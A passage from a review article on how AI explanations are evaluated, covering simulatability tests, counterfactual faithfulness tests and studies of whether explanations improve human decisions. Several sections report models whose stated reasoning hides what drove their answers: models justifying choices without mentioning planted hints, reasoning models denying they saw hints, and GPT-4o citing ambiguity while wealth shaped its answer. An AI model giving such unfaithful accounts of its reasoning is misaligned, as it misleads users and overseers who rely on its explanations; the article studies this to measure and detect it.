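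The rest of the gain is small but statistically significant in every family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay and a junior position, among other factors. When the employee's education and time at the company increased, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

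The researchers attribute this advantage to privileged self-knowledge. The advantage persists in the Gemma models, which have no hidden reasoning trace. But it does not require a model to observe how it reached a particular answer. A model that associates short employment with leaving will tend to use that association in its predictions and mention it when asked for reasons. Its explanation could then be informative even if the model composed it from scratch.

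### People as predictors

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested people as well as models. Twenty-eight volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Language models wrote three of the seven kinds of follow-up question, and the other four came from editing the original question in a set way, such as changing "all" to "some".

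The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each kind, that is 14 more correct answers out of 700, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

The model predictors seemed to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 30 to 32 for the weaker GPT-3.5. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to guess every time. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 62.2% to 80.7%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 74.5% to 91.0%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 83.5% to 88.6%. About three quarters of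 the improvement came from attempting more questions.

The models' predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with about half the time for random yes-or-no guesses. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other, so it is unclear how far results from model predictors apply to human users.

### Highlighted sentences and written reasoning

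In June, the same two researchers compared different kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small language models answered 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage.

Some explanations came from a feature-attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. The researchers put the most influential sentence, word or both into a fixed template, or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as a fluent sentence. The other explanations were the models' own rationales, written before the answer as step-by-step reasoning or after it as a justification. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

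| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fluent versions did much worse than the plain quotations, which is more evidence that readable text can be uninformative. The choice of sentence also mattered, at least for Llama, where a randomly chosen one gave a gain of only 4.5 points.

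These gains may still come largely from information about the passage. The paper's formulas include the passage in what the predictor sees, but the printed prompts leave it out. If the prompts are complete, any quotation from the passage gave GPT-5-mini facts it otherwise lacked. In one example, the second question asked when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and this description of the input led GPT-5-mini to change its prediction from a date to "no answer", which was correct.

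Results from swapping explanations support this interpretation. Step-by-step reasoning from another model gave 79% to 98% of the gain that the model's own reasoning gave. Hong and Roth conclude that the gain comes mainly from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may not apply elsewhere. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' explanations for users were more predictive of the models' behavior than their private reasoning, which was more than five times as long. A short explanation may make the important factors easier to find.

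### Predicting behaviour without its cause

If an explanation helps predict the model's outputs on changed inputs, it contains information about how those outputs vary, at least for the inputs tested. If the model's own explanations also help more than other models' explanations of the same answer, some of that information is specific to the model. Reference-based scores don't show whether an explanation contains either kind of information.

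The test doesn't establish what causes the model's outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related outputs. Even if that is true, a helpful explanation may not be faithful. "It detects collapsed lungs" had a gain of 0.10 even though the classifier detected only tubes. If an engineer removed the tubes from all 100 images, the classifier would flag none of them. Predictions based on this explanation would then be right in 50 cases instead of 70, while those based on "it detects tubes" would all still be right.

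The choice of inputs is therefore crucial, and each option has a drawback. The February researchers used real records because artificial edits can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. But real records preserve the correlations that let a false explanation predict well. Allowing only two features to differ reduces this problem because some pairs of records will separate features that usually go together, though it can't separate features that always occur together in the data.

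A faithful explanation can also fail the simulatability test. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's complete list of weights is perfectly faithful but almost useless to someone trying to predict its outputs. A reliable rule of thumb may be more useful than the true cause to someone who only wants to know when a model is likely to output yes, but an engineer who wants to repair the tube-detecting classifier needs the cause.

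## Counterfactual faithfulness: whether the stated reasons change the output

In a counterfactual faithfulness test, an engineer changes one factor in the input, keeps the rest the same, and runs the model again to see whether that factor affects the output. The engineer then checks whether the explanation named that factor.

An explanation can fail by naming a factor that has no effect on the output (a false citation) or by leaving out a factor that does (an omission). The hospital's text described the collapsed lung correctly for 72 X-rays. The engineer makes two edited copies of each, one without the collapse and one without the chest tube.

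| Factor removed | Images still flagged | Texts that cite the factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 | False citation |
| Chest tube | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 | Omission |

All 72 texts describe their images accurately, but each one omits a cause of the output and cites something that is not a cause. Checking for both errors matters because a text that listed everything in the picture would omit no causes but would cite many things that are not causes.

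### Planted hints and inserted words

Two studies from 2023 applied this idea to explanations written by language models. Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pattern lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

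Turpin and colleagues planted a factor. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a language model to search for one by inserting words that would change another model's prediction. They then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. In one example, the model being tested had to compare a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the sentence might or might not be true. When "suit" was changed to "blue suit", it answered that the sentence contradicted the description, which is reasonable. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

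For the worst model on each of three datasets, the researchers found an unmentioned insertion of this kind for 37% to 59% of the inputs. They tried many insertions on each input and needed only one to succeed, so these figures are not the share of explanations that were unfaithful. The test detects only omissions.

### A measure that covers both errors

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it again preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of trials. The explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender. One correctly stated that only the younger candidate's description mentioned problem-solving skills.

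To measure such errors, the researchers have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collect 50 responses to each version. If concept $C$ has the value $c$ in question $x$, and the edits give it $n$ other values $c'$, its causal effect is

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big),$$

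where $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged, and grows as they move apart. The explanation-implied effect, $EE$, is the share of explanations, across all versions of the question, that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between $CE$ and $EE$ across the question's concepts.

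One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined". GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined".

| Concept | Causal effect on GPT-4o | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
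| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they estimate all the questions together, but their estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. The edits are more informative. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the men's actions were ambiguous, which is true. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, though his actions were just as ambiguous. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model avoid judging people whose social status is given.

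When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a medical question about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on its answer, 0.32, but none of its explanations cited it. Every explanation cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

Average scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.56 to 0.75 on questions about social bias and 0.30 to 0.50 on medical questions, with 30 questions of each kind. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. A single score doesn't show which omissions matter most to the people affected.

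### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they have more room to mention what influenced them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them by putting a suggested answer in the prompt as a hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarizes other cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had evidently influenced their answers.

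Both named models are now old, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still report other reasons that influenced the answer. The test shows that the account is incomplete, which is serious if someone relies on it to reveal improper influences.

Newer evidence suggests that larger models are better at a related task, editing an input so that their own prediction changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested such edits and found a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success rate. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, so plausibility rose along with success. As in Yeo and colleagues' study, general ability could explain both.

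### Experiments on ordinary conversations

*Would this change your answer?* extends the method beyond planted hints. The researchers collected 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each such behaviour, it ran about 10 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses each time.

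In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code with two parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of numbers produced by the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30 responses.

Opus also wrote an explanation of each behaviour, but the researchers didn't assume these were correct, so they took their test claims from the experiments. Each claim is that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15 points, and left out the cases in between. False claims are hard to spot because they come from edits that Opus had picked as worth trying.

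Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,294 claims about Gemma after reading only the original conversations. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.814, so it could usually tell true claims from false ones. The activation-reading tools discussed earlier didn't raise this score, and descriptions from a natural language autoencoder lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge claims about themselves, on about 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively. Both improved substantially on new cases and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score. However, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well after training on the same examples, and the reverse was also true. The training evidently taught the models facts about their behaviour that another model could learn equally well.

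Training the models to write explanations was less successful. The researchers tested this with two kinds of hint. In the first, the user gave an opinion while asking whether someone had behaved badly. In the second, a multiple-choice question included a suggested answer, such as one attributed to a Stanford professor. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, but in half the cases it would have given the same answer without the hint. The table shows how often explanations cited the hint.

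| Explainer | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not matter | Suggested answer mattered | Suggested answer did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations cited an influential opinion 84% of the time, up from 1%. But the trained model cited the opinion almost as often when it had made no difference, so training had mostly replaced omissions with false citations. A test that counted only omissions would miss the false citations and rate the training a great success. The larger model learned, to some extent, to distinguish opinions that had made a difference from those that hadn't.

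The researchers also gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict the effects of edits on new cases. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

These results seem to conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which all 18 models' explanations helped. The researchers suggest that the tasks explain the difference. The February study mostly used short records of people and a fixed set of answers, while theirs used mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations. This is plausible because the earlier gains probably came mostly from assumptions that many models share, which are less useful for predicting behaviour that researchers selected because it was unexpected.

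### Small effects and unnatural edits

A test that checks only whether the answer changes will miss smaller effects. Suppose that removing an object from a photograph lowers a model's confidence in "yes" from 95% to 55%. The answer is still "yes", though the object clearly mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore measures the total variation distance between the probabilities before and after the edit,

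$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

which is ½(0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40 in this case. The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the edited factor. Correlation also prevents an easy way to cheat. An explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every factor, so it always passes the simpler test, but its mentions don't vary with the size of the effect and earn it no credit.

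*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models by removing single objects from thousands of photographs. Average scores on the simpler test were between 0.90 and 0.95, while average correlations were between 0.13 and 0.30. The test scores were high only because few answers changed. If 10% of answers change and the explanations mention the object in half of those cases, the score is still 0.95. Correlations for all eight models on both datasets were higher when the models answered first and explained afterwards than when they reasoned before answering.

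The probabilities may matter less than the switch to correlation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that the correlation between mentions and simple changes of answer predicts most of the variation in the probability-based score.

Edits can also make an input unnatural, so that the model reacts to the editing rather than to the missing factor. To check this, the researchers in the photograph study ran 500 images through the same editing software with an instruction to preserve the content. One model, which answered before explaining, changed its answer for 3.6% of these images, compared with 9.4% when the software removed an object. The objects evidently mattered overall, but the editing itself could account for more than a third of the changed answers, and it isn't possible to tell from this test which ones.

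Inserted text can have the same effect. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked language models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked, such as the date of a film director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. For one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, but two further versions of the experiment did not clearly confirm it. The strongest result was that irrelevant sentences changed the choice more when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. Without irrelevant sentences as a comparison, some of this effect would have looked like evidence that the stated reasons were faithful.

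Another safeguard is to repeat an edit in a different way. In the August study, an agent redid each edit from a short description, and the researchers kept the claims for which the result held, roughly 90% of them.

### Combined and unsuspected causes

A factor may matter only in combination with another. When Opus renamed just "max" in the code example, Gemma's error rate fell from 87% to 17%, and when it renamed just "min", the rate fell to 7%. Someone who tried only one of these edits might attribute the error to that name alone, when the pair caused it.

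Editing one factor at a time is more misleading when either of two factors is enough to produce the output. If a classifier flags any X-ray that shows a tube or a collapsed lung, removing one of them from an image that has both doesn't change the output. If an explanation correctly cites both, the test would count each citation as false. Researchers can remove both at once, but ten factors have 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations. Matton and colleagues leave combined edits to future work and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

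The test also covers only the factors that someone thought to change, so it can prove that an explanation omits a particular cause, but not that it includes every cause. An automated search at least covers more factors. In the August study, researchers asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, to choose two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Given that prompt, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the programme's popularity. The search showed that the programme's position in the list mattered more. The model chose it in 30 of 30 responses when it came first, but in only four of 30 when it came last.

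*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a more basic objection. These tests compare only a model's outputs, so they may measure whether its statements are consistent with its behaviour and reveal nothing about its internal process. That is a fair limit on what the tests can prove. But "I flagged this image because of the collapsed lung" is also a claim about how the image affected the verdict, and we can refute that claim by editing the image, without looking inside the model.

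### A bank's reasons for refusing credit

Even unlimited edits would not resolve every dispute, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. "Because of the tube" might mean that the classifier would not have flagged the image without the tube, or that the tube alone was enough for it to flag the image. Shanklin and colleagues choose which claim to test based on the explanation's purpose.

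Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which reasons to give a refused applicant. It starts with an approved reference profile, changes one factor at a time to the applicant's value, and records how much each change raises the predicted risk. A factor's contribution is its average effect over every possible order of changes, and the notice to the applicant names the factors with the largest contributions.

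Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The short history adds 4 points in the half of the possible orders where it comes after the heavy use and nothing in the rest, so its average is 2.

| Factor | Contribution under the bank's procedure | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
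|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent inquiries. Those factors have the largest shares of the 9.5-point difference, so the notice is faithful if "principal reasons" means the largest shares. But it omits the two factors that change the score most when each factor is changed alone. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

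Choosing factors by their individual effects isn't always better. Suppose the 4 points apply when either factor is bad, and both are. Correcting only one would change nothing, so each factor's individual effect would be zero. The bank's procedure would still assign 2 points to each.

The reference profile also affects the result. The bank's researchers illustrate their method with a profile at the 75th percentile, a favourable level, on every factor. Suppose an applicant has a six-year credit history, successful applicants near the threshold have seven years, and the favourable profile has 20. Compared with the favourable profile, the applicant's short history may look like a principal reason for the refusal, though it is only a year shorter than that of successful applicants near the threshold. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice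 should explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it. They find no equally clear answer to how a notice should treat factors that act together.

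## Whether explanations improve human decisions

Most people who read an explanation have a decision to make, such as how to treat a patient or whether to share a photograph. Decision studies mainly measure how often people decide correctly when they have both the AI's advice and an explanation of it.

Researchers compare the accuracy of people who see an AI's advice and its explanation with three other accuracies. Comparing it with the accuracy of people working alone shows whether the AI helps, and comparing it with the accuracy of the AI alone shows whether the people add anything. If people and AI together are more accurate than either alone, researchers call the result complementary performance. Only the third comparison, with people who get the same advice without the explanation, shows what the explanation adds.

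### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose a radiologist gets yes-or-no advice on 100 X-rays from a classifier that is right about 80 of them. These are invented results for three versions of the advice:

| What the radiologist sees | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected (underreliance) | Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
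|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 72 |
| Advice and a persuasive explanation | 68 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 72 |
| Advice and an explanation that exposes errors | 68 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation prevents eight mistakes and causes eight others, so its effect does not show in total accuracy. With the last explanation, the radiologist does better than the classifier.

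An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping anyone spot an error. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, and suppose the explanation raises the rate at which people accept advice by $d$, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their accuracy then changes by

$$ad - (1-a)d = (2a-1)d.$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time and people accept its advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 6 points simply because they agree with it more.

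Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by the outcome. If two loan applicants have identical records and the AI predicts that both will repay, accepting its advice counts as overreliance only for the one who later defaults. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the decision-maker could expect the AI to do better than they would in that case. This is a fairer way to judge the decision-maker, but most experiments use the outcome because the researchers know the right answers. The figures below are also based on outcomes.

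### Experiments up to 2024

Early studies often reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have raised their accuracy to 87.0%, the same as the AI's.

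Bansal and colleagues instead used AI models about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted influential words. For the test questions, it was a short argument adapted from or modelled on a preparation book.

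On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or test questions either. On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining only the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This didn't happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

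Clinicians had a similar problem in a randomized study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were shown AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

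Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the biased model's 11.3-point loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This result doesn't rule out a benefit, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave accuracy about 4 points lower than without AI.

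*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

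People's skill at the task mattered more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI by itself. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

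Their finding about explanations is fairly weak evidence, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

### Newer trials and meta-analyses

Trials that hold the advice constant are more informative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reported a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices. All of them received AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and half also received explanations in ordinary language. The AI was right 75% of the time.

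Explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be chance. Together these changes give

$$0.75(74.6 - 69.9) + 0.25(37.7 - 40.0) \approx 3$$

percentage points of extra accuracy, a gain that was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned. But it came from agreeing with the AI more often, and participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Even the best-performing group was right only 66.9% of the time, so accepting every piece of advice would have worked better.

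Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them reduced how often participants rejected wrong advice, from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes another preregistered experiment, in which fluent text from a language model didn't solve the problem. The 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. All saw GPT-4o's predictions, and three quarters also saw its explanations, which were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

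None of the three styles significantly affected accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often when they had neutral explanations, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed participants down.

Experts don't necessarily gain more from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a heat map. The table compares this study with three others in which the effect of an explanation can be separated from the effect of advice. Mishra and colleagues had no group without advice, and their figures average over the two ways of presenting the advice.

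| Study | Accuracy without AI | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | – | 62.5% | 65.4% |

Explanations changed accuracy by between −1 and about 3 percentage points. This fits a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which found that AI advice with explanations improves performance only slightly more than the AI's advice alone. Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

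*Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed older data to compare AI advice and explanations with a method that combines independent judgements by people and AI. It covers 16 experimental conditions with explanations and more than 50,000 decisions. The combined method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 conditions. For expert dermatologists, explained advice was no better than unexplained advice, while the combined method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The method did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people were close to guessing and so had little to contribute.

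### Learning from feedback

These experiments may have understated how much explanations help, because people may need to find out whether their decisions were right before they can learn which explanations to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review included conditions with such feedback.

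When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could have produced this difference.

Comparing people who use AI with people or AI alone can't show whether the explanations helped, even when the result is clearly positive. Bansal and colleagues' workers received feedback after every answer. On the beer reviews, they outperformed both the AI and people alone, but they did just as well without explanations. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after each decision and found no gain in accuracy. Their participants made only 20 scored decisions, which may be too few to learn from, so Berger and colleagues'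 call for experiments that vary feedback is reasonable.

### Ratings and proxy tasks

Decision studies are expensive, so researchers often ask people whether they trust or like an explanation, or have them predict the model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from these easier measures match those from real decisions.

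In one study, participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals.

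In the second experiment, people had to judge the fat content themselves. The 65 who saw both kinds of explanation now mostly preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either kind. When it was wrong, they made the correct decision 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists. People therefore mostly preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors, a difference that had not shown up in the prediction task.

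Buçinca and colleagues think people read explanations carefully when their task is to predict what the AI will decide, but often don't make that effort when they just want to make a decision. When they asked 11 other people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. So asking people to think aloud, a standard interview method, may change how they use explanations.

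Adding some kind of explanation to the AI's advice did improve accuracy in this study, from 68% to 74%. The gain is larger than in the table above, but only 19 people received advice alone, and the AI was far better at the task than people without help, who scored 46%.

Other ratings are no more reliable. In Bansal and colleagues' study, workers were more likely to call the AI's help useful when it came with expert-written explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence. On the law school questions, 63% did so, compared with 45% of those who saw only the answer and confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.87). Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. The evaluators' preference for machine-written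 explanations in XPlainVerse is therefore poor evidence that those explanations would help anyone identify a fake.

### A description that people can check

The strongest argument for accurate descriptions of the input is that users can check them against the input itself. If a description is false, or is true but doesn't support the verdict, the user has a reason to reject the verdict. This argument doesn't require the description to reflect how the model reached its verdict.

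Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Checking this from scratch may take a long time, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. It doesn't matter how the AI found the path, or even whether another program drew it.

To improve a decision, an explanation must settle the question as well as be accurate. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted source that says so, the quotation settles the question. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the highlight may be accurate even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. If a deepfake detector reports that "the left hand has six fingers", that is strong evidence of a fake, while "the skin looks smooth"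 could be true of many real portraits.

An explanation may also let people verify one answer but not its opposite. A valid path proves that the maze has an exit, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, one clear flaw can show that a photograph is fake, but no list of realistic details, such as wrinkles and crumbs, can show that it is genuine.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments. In the five where they think the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation was also enough. The pattern is striking, but the theory came after the results, and deciding which explanations allow verification takes some judgement. For instance, Fok and Weld count the arguments about law school questions as unverifiable,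 although a careful reader can check an argument's logic. Someone who didn't know the results might have classified the explanations differently.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), another re-analysis, also suggests that an explanation can help only if it gives people new information about the right answer. In the sentiment experiments it examined, the explanations added almost no such information, which fits with how little they helped. Explanations did help people detect deceptive texts, a task people did poorly alone. An accurate description of an obvious feature may therefore not improve decisions, even if it is easy to check.

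Explanations are harder to check in radiology and deepfake detection than in mazes, because checking a claim may take nearly as much skill as judging the image. A radiologist can check whether the lung has pulled away from the chest wall, but a patient probably can't. A layperson can count the fingers in a suspected deepfake but may not know how a shadow should fall.

People also often fail to check explanations when they could. The ingredient lists in Buçinca and colleagues' study described the photographs, and some were visibly wrong, yet people accepted the AI's wrong answers about half the time. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment on misinformation in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. Checking seems to work best when the error is obvious. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation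 made people rely less on incorrect answers specifically.

### Useful without being faithful, and faithful without being useful

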